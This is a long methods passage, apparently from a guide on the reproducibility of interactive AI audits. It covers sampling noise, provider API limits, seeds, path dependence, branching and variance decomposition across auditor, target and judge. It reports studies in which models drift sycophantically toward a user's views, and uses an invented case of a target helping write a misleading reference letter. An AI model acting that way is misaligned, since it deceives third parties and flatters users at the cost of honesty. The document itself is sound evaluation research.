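Rounding differences caused by server load can change the result when the target is about as likely to begin its reply with "I can't" as with "Here's". A target that is almost certain to refuse the dishonest letter will refuse it however busy the server is. Rounding can affect any of the thousands of tokens in a conversation, compared with the single token of a questionnaire answer.

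The effect can be large enough to change a published score. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With the usual 16-bit numbers, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, had a standard deviation across the combinations of about 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. The standard deviation was below 2 points for two models that don't write out long reasoning. The variation on this test disappeared with 32-bit numbers, which are rounded far less.

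In one of their examples, two answers to the same question diverged at a point where the two most likely next tokens were "know" and "have". One set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

Yuan and colleagues recommend either sampling several runs and reporting error bars, or using 32-bit arithmetic for a single run at temperature 0. Several runs are better for value scores, because a perfectly repeatable run is still only one conversation. They also warn that rounding noise widens the spread between sampled runs, which then overstates the model's own variability. But someone who uses a model through a provider gets the rounding noise too, so a spread used to predict the next run should include it.

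### What providers let a researcher fix

Most researchers use commercial models through an API, the interface by which programs send requests, and recent APIs offer less control over sampling than older ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature, top_p and top_k as removed from the API version of 21 October 2026, which returns an error if a request contains them. Earlier versions return the error for any non-default value on Claude 4.7 and later models. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead, which can change what it writes but can't turn off random sampling.

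Researchers can't run Claude Opus 4.7 or any newer Claude model at temperature 0. A few older models still allow it through an earlier API version, but Anthropic doesn't promise to keep any of them available beyond 17 February 2027.

A researcher who gets the error at least knows that the setting had no effect. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, silently ignores the same settings on Opus 4.7. Researchers who use OpenRouter could therefore report a temperature of 0 in good faith, although the model never used that setting.

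Anthropic has also removed prefilled replies, the pre-written openings that Shen and colleagues used on open models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Fable 5.2 rejects them, as Fable 5.1 did. Reasoning is always on in Fable 5.2, so even a one-digit questionnaire answer can follow reasoning that differs from run to run.

The API also limits how researchers can branch or replay conversations with Claude. Claude returns its reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the researcher's software sends back with the next turn. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether the system prompt, tools and messages before each block are unchanged, to stop other developers from extracting the reasoning to train their own models. If an auditor rewrites the office manager's second message but keeps the target's later replies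 and thinking blocks, the request fails. Plain rollback should still work, because it deletes the end of a conversation without changing what came before.

The check applies to every account on Fable 5.2, but on Opus 5.5 it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Two teams can therefore send the same edited conversation to Opus 5.5 and get different results. On Fable 5.2 and some other models, only the account that produced a thinking block, or an account linked to it, can use that block, so a second team can continue a shared transcript, but the target will continue without its earlier reasoning.

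OpenAI once offered a seed for its GPT models. *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (OpenAI, 2023) promised "(mostly) consistent outputs" and introduced a fingerprint, a code returned with each reply that identifies the model weights and server configuration used. The company expected the configuration to change a few times a year, and warned that replies could differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, notes that requests with a higher limit on reply length are generally less repeatable.

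OpenAI has since archived the recipe. A developer on OpenAI's forum reports in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the older Chat Completions interface marks the seed as deprecated and that the newer Responses interface has no such setting. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* recommends Responses for new projects. A new study shouldn't rely on this seed, which never guaranteed an exact repeat.

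### Open-weight models on a deterministic server

A researcher who runs an open-weight model also controls the server and can get exact repeats even with random sampling. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, adopted the fix from Thinking Machines Lab and added a seed for each request. SGLang uses the seed to generate a random adjustment to each token's score, then picks the token with the highest adjusted score. If the adjustments come from the right probability distribution, each token is as likely to be chosen as in ordinary random sampling, but the same text and seed always give the same token.

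LMSYS tested the program by sending prompts 50 times in batches of varying size and composition. In normal mode, one set of prompts that shared a long opening produced up to 18 different outputs, while every test in deterministic mode produced only one. Deterministic mode made replies take 34% longer on average with the two faster attention routines. When it was released in September 2025, it didn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and include many of the largest open models.

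Because of the slowdown, a researcher gets about 26% fewer conversations in the same machine time, which makes the standard error about 16% larger. This loss of precision is reasonable if someone needs to reproduce a particular transcript, but hard to justify if the only aim is a precise average.

Without deterministic serving, a fixed seed is unlikely to reproduce a whole conversation. If rounding moves the boundary between two tokens by one percentage point, the same random number will select a different token about 1% of the time. If a conversation contains 300 such shifts, the chance that none of them changes a token is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

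### Seeding all three models

Fixing only the target's seed doesn't make a conversation about Tom repeatable. If the auditor mentions Tom's children in one run and his sick mother in the next, the target applies the same random numbers to different probabilities and writes a different reply. The auditor reads those replies, so an unseeded target would change what the auditor writes even if the auditor's seed were fixed. The judge scores the transcript after the conversation ends, so it can't affect the conversation, but without a fixed seed it may give the same transcript a 6 one day and a 7 the next.

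Each request also needs its own seed, which the researcher could derive from the scenario, the rerun, the model's role and the turn. If parallel conversations share one stream of random numbers, the numbers each one gets depend on which request arrives first. Hydari and Iqbal list other influences no seed controls, such as live databases, timeouts and automatic retries. Petri's auditor makes up the tool results, which removes the live data, but a request that times out can still change the course of a conversation.

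In many computer simulations, researchers compare two systems using the same random numbers, which makes the difference between them less noisy. This works badly for comparing two targets. If the random number is again 0.62, a target that gives "punctual" a probability of 0.55 writes "reliable", while a newer version that gives it 0.65 writes "punctual". From then on, the same random numbers decide between different options, and the auditor soon has a different letter to respond to. Replacing the auditor breaks the match even earlier, in its first message. When only the target changes, the system message, the tools and the first user message stay the same, but a researcher can do this by saving and reusing them.

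### A repeatable sample of size one

Fixing the seed doesn't help to estimate the spread of scores, even if it reproduces a run exactly. The five invented reruns of Tom's scenario scored 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8. If the researcher had fixed every seed at the values that led to the 8, all five would have scored 8, with a variance and a standard error of zero. The result would look reliable, but the researcher would have seen only one conversation, with an unusually high score.

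A researcher can get both repeatability and an estimate of the spread by using a different set of seeds for each rerun and publishing them all. Five sets give five different conversations, which anyone with the same deterministic set-up can reproduce. The researcher should choose the seeds before seeing any results, because anyone who tries enough seeds can find a shocking transcript. A single fixed seed is still useful for debugging, for example to check that a change to the logging code hasn't altered the conversations.

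### When models change or disappear

A provider can change how a model runs without changing its name. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announced that text from three models already in use, including Claude Opus 4.7, carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks it as AI-generated. As the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka understands the method, a secret key and the most recent tokens together influence which of the likely tokens the model picks. An experiment run in September and repeated in December under the same model name may therefore use two different sampling procedures.

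The watermark's effect on value scores is probably small, but it may not be zero. If identical recent tokens always push the draw in the same direction, reruns could become slightly more alike, making the spread look smaller than it was. Anthropic also notes that some older models may not reliably add the watermark when a request changes the temperature, so on those models changing the temperature may also change whether the output is watermarked.

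The services that relay requests to a model also change. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored the reasoning effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models. It now passes the setting on, so the same request can lead to a different amount of reasoning than before.

A model's retirement is easier to notice, because requests to the model fail. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. It announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and withdrew the model on 30 November, about 14 months after its release. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again.

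Once a target model is withdrawn, nobody can measure it again. Losing an auditor or judge affects every later measurement, because a change in scores may come from the replacement rather than the target. During the notice period, researchers can run the old and new auditors on the same targets, or have the old and new judges score the same stored transcripts, to see how far the scores shift. An open-weight auditor or judge avoids the problem because researchers can keep a copy of the weights.

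### What to pin and what to log

A researcher should pin (hold constant) as much of the instrument as the provider allows, and log the rest so that others can see what changed:

- The exact model identifier for the target, auditor and judge, with the provider or router, the API version, the date of every request and any fingerprint that came back.
- The settings in each request, including reasoning effort and the limit on reply length. Defaults differ between models, so it is safer to set the effort explicitly. The log should also show which settings the provider rejected or ignored.
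- For open-weight models, a copy of the weights, the version of the serving software, the numerical precision, the type and number of GPUs, and whether deterministic mode was on.
- The random seeds for all three models and the rule that assigns them to requests.
- The seed instructions, generated scenarios, system messages, tool definitions, rubric and turn limit, together with the version of Petri, Bloom or whatever program ran the audit.
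- Failed requests, retries, refusals and abandoned branches, because leaving them out can make a set of conversations look cleaner than it was.
- The full transcript of every conversation, with the judge's scores and justifications. A new judge or a human reader can always rescore a stored transcript, even after all three original models have gone.

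## How early turns shape the rest of a conversation

A stored transcript shows only one of the paths a conversation could have taken. If the target had called Tom "reliable" instead of "punctual" in an early reply, the office manager might have asked whether he was reliable with money, and the conversation might have ended with a different letter. Path dependence is the influence of earlier turns, including chance differences in them, on everything said later. In an interactive probe, it can make reruns diverge, and it can also shift them all in the same direction.

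### Two models that react to each other

The probability of a whole conversation is a product with one factor for each message:

P(conversation) = ∏ₜ P(uₜ | s, u₁, a₁, …, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) × P(aₜ | c, u₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, uₜ)

Here uₜ is the auditor's message in turn t, aₜ is the target's reply, s is the seed instruction, and c is the system message with the list of tools. Everything to the right of a bar is text in the model's context when it writes. For a questionnaire, the product is P(a₁ | q₁) × P(a₂ | q₂) and so on, because each answer depends only on its own question.

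The formula contains two kinds of feedback. The target's own replies become part of its input, so a sympathetic first reply makes a helpful second one more likely. The auditor also chooses its next move based on that first reply.

The target's first reply can affect both what the auditor asks for next and whether the target agrees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first reply to the office manager is equally likely to be sympathetic or firm. After a sympathetic reply, the auditor asks 80% of the time for a misleading letter made up of true sentences, and the target grants 70% of those requests. After a firm reply, the auditor asks 30% of the time, and the target grants 40% of the requests. The letter then appears in 56% of the conversations that began with sympathy (0.8 × 0.7) and in 12% of those that began firmly (0.3 × 0.4).

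If the auditor asked 55% of the time regardless of the first reply, the figures would be 38.5% and 22%. The target's own feedback alone would produce this gap of 16.5 percentage points, and the auditor's reaction to the first reply widens it to 44 points.

### Persistence as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a simple model of a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, used one to measure how far a behaviour in one reply predicts the same behaviour in the next. They studied refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, which are behaviours rather than values, although refusal and sycophancy come close. Each reply either showed the behaviour (+) or didn't (−), which gives four transition probabilities:

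| | Next reply + | Next reply − |
|---|---|---|
| This reply + | P(+ given +) | P(− given +) |
| This reply − | P(+ given −) | P(− given −) |

The trace of this matrix is the sum of the two probabilities of staying put, P(+ given +) and P(− given −). If the previous reply makes no difference, both rows are the same and the trace is exactly 1. Each row adds up to 1, so one eigenvalue of the matrix is always 1, and the other, λ, is the trace minus 1. It has a plain meaning:

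λ = P(+ given +) − P(+ given −)

Let λ be the probability of the behaviour after a reply that showed it, minus its probability after a reply that didn't. After n turns, the difference has shrunk to λⁿ.

Simhi and colleagues ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each of six datasets on three open-weight models. The average trace was 1.31. On one refusal dataset, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer, for a trace of 1.57. The second refusal dataset gave 1.59. Traces were lowest for hallucination, at 1.12 and 1.13. Two closed models showed a similar pattern on the datasets the researchers could use with them, with traces from 1.02 to 1.23 for GPT-5 and 0.99 to 1.40 for Claude Opus 4.5.

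With a λ of 0.57, the effect of one refusal falls to 19 percentage points after three turns and 6 after five. The chain therefore implies that a first reply has little influence on the end of a long conversation. Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three turns back still had a smaller effect of their own, so the influence of early replies lasts longer in real conversations than the chain implies.

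The traces probably overstate the influence of the previous reply. To keep each conversation on one topic, the researchers put similar questions next to each other, so a dangerous question was likely to follow another dangerous question. Even a model with no memory would have refused both. Persistence weakened when the researchers shuffled the questions. They take this as evidence that the influence needs a coherent topic, but shuffling would also weaken persistence if much of it came from the similarity of neighboring questions.

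A further test on Llama-3.1-8B separates the two explanations by comparing replies to the same question after different previous states. The two probabilities of staying in the same state add up to between 1.03 and 1.20, and to 1.17 and 1.05 on the refusal datasets. The previous reply still has an effect, but for refusal it is 5 to 17 percentage points in this model, compared with nearly 60 in the main analysis of all three models.

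The questions in these conversations came in a fixed order regardless of the model's answers. The results therefore include the effect of the model's earlier answers on its later ones, but not the effect of an auditor reacting to the model's answers.

### Early splits in coding and other tasks

The largest study of how repeated runs diverge measures task performance rather than values. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had three models try to fix 500 real software bugs, using two agent programs and two temperature settings. Each of the 12 combinations went through the full set of bugs ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The share of bugs fixed differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of a combination's ten rounds.

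Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation between runs. The standard deviation was 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature 0 and 0.7 to 1.5 points at the developers' recommended settings.

Bjarnason and colleagues also measured where two runs of the same task first differed. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median was token 5 at its usual temperature of 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. The first difference typically came within the first 1% of a run.

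After such a difference, one run can fail a task that another solves. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change how the web framework Django steps through pages of results. Two runs at temperature 0 shared their first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

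If two runs choose the same token 87% of the time, half of all pairs will have split by the fifth token, and most of those splits will be harmless changes of wording. An early split therefore doesn't by itself mean that the first tokens are especially important. At temperature 0, the runs stayed identical about ten times as long, but their final scores varied just as much.

In an older experiment, Laban and Hayashi (2025, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*) gave 15 models tasks such as writing code or database queries, either in one message or piece by piece over several turns. They ran each version ten times and measured the gap between a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores on the same task, on a scale from 0 to 100. When tasks were given over several turns, the gap averaged about 50 points.

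They also lowered the temperature for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. With a single message, temperature 0 cut the gap to 2.8 points for GPT-4o and 6.8 points for GPT-4o-mini. In conversation, the gap stayed at about 30 points for both models, even when the simulated user was also at temperature 0. Both sides of a conversation build on a small difference, so it can grow more than it could in a single reply.

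Those models are old, but newer ones still lose accuracy when a task arrives in pieces. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell by an average of between 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B.

Li and colleagues then tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause it to do worse in conversation. They took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than it did with the full task in one message. In each, they replaced one earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", sent the recorded user messages that followed, and let the model write its later replies again. They repeated this for different replies, replacing one at a time, and got 1,440 usable results.

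At least one of these edits improved the final score in 63.7% of the conversations. Among conversations with a pass-or-fail task, 48.4% had an edit that turned failure into success. But the researchers had selected conversations that went badly and tried about six edits on each, so chance could account for some of these improvements. A model with a 10% chance of succeeding on any new attempt would succeed at least once in six attempts 47% of the time, even if the edits had no effect.

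The better evidence comes from a control on 40 of the Qwen3-14B conversations, where the researchers also replayed the user's messages without editing anything. The edits raised the score by 0.085 more than the unedited replays did (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.154). So the model's earlier words affect the result, but by less than the headline percentages suggest.

The position of the edited reply hardly mattered. The effect of an edit had almost no correlation with the reply's distance from the end of the conversation (−0.005), and editing replies nearer the start helped only slightly more (−0.139). Most edits changed nothing, but a few replies in a given conversation matter a great deal, and they can come at any point.

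### Opinions, values and style over many turns

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to an interactive probe of values. An auditor held five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese with 13 models about 38 claims, such as whether euthanasia should be legal. It played a user who agreed with the claim, disagreed or was undecided. In half of the conversations, it asked for the model's opinion with growing insistence. In the other half, it never asked but argued its side, and a judge assessed whether the model gave in. The judge classified the model as agreeing, disagreeing, staying neutral or refusing to engage.

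Nogueira and colleagues base their main results on only the last reply, but for 300 conversations they also had the judge give a verdict after every turn. Of the 289 conversations with a valid verdict at every turn, only 31.5% kept the same verdict throughout. In 26.6%, the target began neutral or unwilling and ended in agreement, and in 22.5% it began neutral or unwilling and ended in disagreement.

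Most of this movement was towards the user. When the auditor argued for one side and asked for an opinion, the target took that side in 22% of conversations after the first turn and 71% after the fifth. When the auditor argued without asking for an opinion, the share rose from 41% to 78%.

An unreliable judge could produce some of these changes. When the researchers reworded the judge's instructions, 8% of its verdicts on the same transcripts changed. If about 4% of verdicts were wrong at random, a series of five would contain a false change in about 18% of steady conversations. That is well below the 68.5% of conversations in which the verdict changed.

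Nogueira and colleagues also ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings. Most targets changed their position during a conversation, but the two runs reached the same final verdict in 117 pairs, or 79.1%. Most of the change must therefore come from something that recurs in both runs, such as steady pressure from the user.

In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) measured values more directly, using two pairs of opposed values from Schwartz's theory: self-direction against security, and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate which values a text expresses. At each of ten turns, they subtracted the standardised score for one value from the score for its opposite. They ran each conversation with five random seeds and always used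 the same first user message.

With no instruction to favour either value, Qwen3-14B leaned strongly towards self-direction at first, but this lean weakened by 0.87 standard deviations between the first and last turns. A system message could make the early lean stronger without making it last. When the system message favoured self-direction and the user pushed for security, Qwen scored 2.10 in the first reply but only 0.1 to 0.4 from the second reply onwards, so testing only the first reply would have made the system message look highly effective.

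This decline didn't occur in every case. Without instructions, Qwen's lean towards universalism over power grew by 0.97. Llama-3.1-8B moved towards self-direction and universalism during the conversation, while Llama-3.1-70B moved towards self-direction and hardly changed on universalism versus power. The probe is only moderately accurate, and nobody has checked its scores in these conversations against human judgments. It reads activations that reflect the whole conversation, so it may pick up the user's values as well as the target's.

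Some conversations drift towards a style that depends on which models take part. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, first with copies of themselves and then with each other. They turned each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and removed the part of the embedding due to the topic. When models debated copies of themselves, all the debates started in much the same region, but each model's debates ended in a region characteristic of that model. Repeated runs with three seeds ended in similar regions.

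Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors. In the best-known example, Anthropic found that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols.

When two different models talked, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model debated a copy of itself. Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way towards its partners' usual end points, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku tends to do.

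These embeddings mostly capture style. Ko and Geiping measured opinions separately by giving each model a short questionnaire after every turn, and found no single pattern. Some models moved towards neutral, GPT models assigned to oppose a claim became more supportive of it, and Grok kept a strong position. An auditor's habits can therefore influence a target's style without changing its opinions in a predictable way. Even a change that recurs in every rerun may be specific to that pair of models, so a second auditor is needed to test whether the target changes in the same way with a different model.

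### Drift that recurs and branching that doesn't

A researcher can separate the two effects by writing the score of run r at turn t as:

score(r, t) = m(t) + d(r, t)

Here m(t) is the average at turn t over infinitely many reruns, and d(r, t) is how far run r is from that average. Systematic drift is a change in m(t) from one turn to the next. Chance branching is the spread of d(r, t) across runs.

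Suppose the judge scores the conversation about Tom after every turn, and ten reruns all begin at 2. If all ten end at 6, the conversations drift but don't branch. If five stay at 2 and five climb to 10, the final average is also 6, but no conversation ends near it. You can't tell these cases apart from a single transcript, because a climb from 2 to 6 could happen every time or only rarely.

Drift is part of how the target behaves in this kind of conversation, so more reruns will measure it more precisely but won't eliminate it. It also means that the turn limit can greatly affect the results. In Nogueira and colleagues' data, targets matched an insistent user 22% of the time when measured after one turn and 71% when measured after five. Petri and Petri Bloom have different default turn limits, so they could give the same target different scores even if everything else were equal.

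Branching is noise to someone who wants an average, but it also shows what the target can do. The five reruns of Tom's scenario that scored 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 contain one serious deception, if the threshold is 7. Bjarnason and colleagues use two measures that make such results easier to interpret. If c of m runs show a behaviour, and someone picks k of the m runs at random, then:

P(at least one shows it) = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

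P(all show it) = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. For Tom, with one deception in five runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in three runs chosen from those five is 1 − 4/10, or 60%, and the chance of seeing it in all three is zero. In the coding study, one set-up fixed 34.4% of bugs on a single try, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and only 15.5% on all five.

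The first measure suits a developer who wants to know whether a model would ever help deceive an employer, since a model with many users gets many tries. The second suits someone who wants to show that the model does so reliably. Neither replaces the average, and both depend on the number of tries.

### Scripts, replays and branches

Researchers can reduce path dependence by holding part of the conversation fixed. Each way of doing this also limits what the score means.

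The simplest way to make reruns more comparable is to script the user's turns in advance. This removes the auditor's choices and its token costs. Simhi and colleagues in effect did this by asking a fixed series of questions. The target receives the same requests in every rerun, but its replies can still differ because it reacts to its own earlier ones.

The script can't respond to what the target writes, though. If the target has refused to write any letter, a third message of "Thanks, now make the part about money warmer" makes no sense, and the target may become confused or recognise that it is being tested. A script also can't follow up a promising partial concession, which is the main reason to use an auditor. Nogueira and colleagues chose free conversation for this reason and accepted that individual transcripts would vary.

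Replaying recorded user turns gives more natural messages, because an auditor or a person wrote them in a real exchange. It works well for testing what Li and colleagues asked, which is what happens if one of the model's replies changes while the user messages stay the same. But the recorded user can't react to the edit. If a firm refusal from the target would have made the office manager give up, the replay won't show that.

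A replay is also a poor way to compare two targets. The office manager's messages respond to the first target's replies, so the second target would receive objections to things it never wrote. Results can also vary when the same replay is run again. Li and colleagues ran 60 of their most influential edits three times each at temperature 0, and only 43 had the same kind of effect (better, worse or unchanged) every time. An edited replay therefore needs to be compared with unedited replays, which at least doubles the number of runs.

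The third method lets both models write their turns freely but starts several continuations from one shared opening. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, used it to find failures in customer-service agents, so their study also concerns task performance. Their program saves the full state of a conversation before each user turn. A model picks a turn where a different user message would probably change the outcome and writes three alternatives. The program then continues with the one least like the original.

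On a set of airline tasks, four full conversations per task used 715,000 tokens. Replacing two of the four with branches reduced this by 8%, to 658,000, and revealed failures in the same number of tasks. The reduction is small because each branch still runs to the end of the conversation. Branching revealed 18.4 failures per 100,000 tokens, compared with 16.4 for full conversations alone.

Having a program choose unusual user messages on purpose is useful for finding failures, but the share of branches that fail is weak evidence of how the model behaves with ordinary users. To estimate an average, the auditor has to write each new continuation as it normally would, without access to the other branches. Petri's rollback doesn't meet this condition, because the auditor still has its earlier attempts in context.

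### Variance before and after the branching point

Branches also show how much of the variance was already settled when the conversation split. Let H be the opening up to the branching point and Y the final score. A standard identity, the law of total variance, divides the variance of Y in two:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | H]) + E[Var(Y | H)]

The total variance in results is the variance between the average results of different openings plus the average variance between continuations of the same opening.

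Suppose a researcher runs four openings of Tom's scenario, each up to the point where the office manager has answered the first refusal, and continues each one three times. The scores are invented:

| Opening | Final scores | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2, 2, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3, 6, 6 | 5 | 3 |

The variance that arises after the branching point is the average of the last column, which is 2. To estimate the variance that arises before it, the researcher starts with the variance of the four means. Their overall mean is 4.5, the squared distances from it add up to 11, and dividing by 3 gives 3.67. Because each mean comes from only three continuations, chance adds 2/3 to this figure on average. Subtracting that leaves 3.

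The estimated total variance is 3 + 2 = 5, so 60% of it arose before the conversations split. Four openings are too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same with forty.

Branching conversations from a shared opening makes the estimate of the scenario's average less precise. With a variance of 3 between openings and 2 between continuations of the same opening, twelve separate conversations give a standard error of √(5/12), or 0.65. Four openings with three continuations each give √(3/4 + 2/12), or 0.96, because conversations with the same opening share its effect. Twelve continuations of a single opening give √(3 + 2/12), or 1.78, but a researcher who treated them as independent would report √(2/12), or 0.41.

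Reusing openings saves some money, but not enough here to make up for the lost precision. If the opening accounts for 40% of a conversation's cost, the twelve branched conversations cost as much as 8.8 separate ones, which would give a standard error of about 0.75. For the same money, adding a second continuation to each opening makes an average more precise only if the variance after the split times the cost of the opening is more than twice the variance before the split times the cost of a continuation. That condition fails here because 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 is less than 2 × 3 × 0.6 = 3.6.

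Branching is much better for testing the effect of one message. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether mentioning Tom's children makes the target more willing to mislead. The researcher continues each opening twice, mentioning the children in only one continuation. If the mention has about the same effect after every opening, the opening's own effect on the scores cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. The difference then has a variance of 2 + 2 = 4, compared with 5 + 5 = 10 for two separate conversations, so the researcher needs 40% as many pairs for the same precision.

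The researcher can also repeat this with a later branching point. Apart from sampling error, the variance that arises before the split can only grow as the split moves later, because a longer opening determines more of the outcome. If that variance were 1 after the second turn, 3 after the third and 3.2 after the fourth, the exchange in the third turn would be the one to read closely.

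## What makes scores differ: scenario, auditor, target or judge

Ten reruns of Tom's scenario show how much the score varies by chance, but not how much it would change with another scenario, a pushier auditor or a stricter judge. A researcher claiming that one model deceives employers more readily than another needs to know how much of the gap between their scores comes from the models and how much from those other choices.

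### Splitting a score into its sources

Suppose every target goes through the same scenarios with the same auditors and judges, and a higher score means more deception. A simple model splits each score into parts:

score = μ + t + s + a + j + ts + ta + tj + e

μ is the overall average. The single letters are main effects, which measure how far this target (t), scenario (s), auditor (a) or judge (j) moves scores up or down overall. For example, a pushy auditor raises every target's score. The double letters are interactions. For example, ta is the extra amount by which one auditor raises or lowers one target's score, perhaps because this target gives way to appeals to pity and this auditor makes a lot of them. The residual e contains everything else, including chance differences between reruns and the judge's inconsistency.

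The variance of each term is its variance component, written V(ta) and so on. When a researcher compares two targets under identical conditions, s, a and j are the same on both sides and cancel. The error variance that remains in each target's average is:

error variance = V(ts)/nₛ + V(ta)/nₐ + V(tj)/nⱼ + V(e)/N

The n's are the numbers of scenarios, auditors and judges, and N is the total number of conversations with each target. If the terms are independent, the difference between two targets' scores has twice this variance.

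New scenarios shrink the first term, and more conversations of any kind shrink the last. But with a single auditor nₐ is 1, so V(ta) stays at its full size however many conversations the researcher runs. The same goes for a single judge. In the table below, the invented components are 1 for V(ts), 0.25 for V(ta), 0.09 for V(tj) and 2 for V(e), with four conversations per scenario:

| Design | Scenario term | Auditor term | Judge term | Residual | Error variance |
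|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 conversations, one auditor, one judge | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 conversations, one auditor, one judge | 0.004 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.35 |
| 100 conversations, two auditors, one judge | 0.04 | 0.125 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 100 conversations, two auditors, two judges | 0.04 | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

Splitting the original 100 conversations between two auditors helps more than running 900 extra ones with the first auditor.

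If every conversation uses the same auditor, the usual standard error leaves out the auditor's effect on scores, because it is calculated from the spread between conversations and that effect is common to all of them. As the number of conversations grows, the reported interval narrows around a value that would have been different with another auditor. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulated the same problem for the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. Intervals that ignored these choices contained the true value less often as the number of items grew. In two real applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

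### Generalizability theory

Education researchers have long faced this problem, because a pupil's mark depends on the essay topic and the examiner as well as on the pupil. They estimate the components using generalizability theory. Conditions that could have been different, such as topic and examiner, are called facets. A first study (the G-study) crosses the facets with one another and estimates a variance component for each. A second step (the D-study) puts those components into the formula above to predict the error of designs that haven't been run.

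The theory's coefficient for rankings is the share of the variance in the targets' averages that reflects real differences between targets:

Eρ² = V(t) / (V(t) + error variance)

If V(t) is 1, the four designs in the table have coefficients of 0.71, 0.74, 0.78 and 0.81. With one auditor and one judge, the coefficient cannot exceed 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.09), or 0.75. A second coefficient, Φ, is used for claims about absolute levels. Its error variance also includes the main effects of scenario, auditor and judge, so it is never higher than the first coefficient.

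Close agreement between reruns can overstate how reliable a judge's grades are. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) simulated three judge models that graded 120 short texts five times under each of four wordings of the same instructions. Repeated runs of a single set-up agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the choice of model and wording was counted as error, the ranking coefficient for one grade was 0.74. Grading each text five times with the same set-up raised it to 0.78, while four grades spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

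The researcher also has to decide whether to treat a facet as random or fixed. If the auditor represents any competent auditor, ta is error. If the researcher only wants to know how targets behave with this particular auditor, ta becomes part of what the study measures, and the coefficient rises without any new data. This is legitimate as long as the stated conclusion is limited to that auditor.

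Estimating precisely how much of the variance in scores comes from the auditor takes more auditors than most studies can afford. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance between the three models' average grades was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. With two or three auditors, a study can show that the choice of auditor matters but can only roughly estimate how much.

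The ranking coefficient also depends on which targets are in the study. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, broke down the variance in 350,000 scores that judge models gave to written answers. When the comparison was limited to ten current frontier models, differences between them accounted for 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance on three of four question sets. So a set-up that easily distinguishes a weak model from a strong one may fail to distinguish two strong ones.

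### SimpleAudit's three checks

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) varied the target, the auditor and the judge together. They built SimpleAudit, an open-source program for organisations such as a Norwegian public agency choosing between models when no Norwegian safety benchmark exists.

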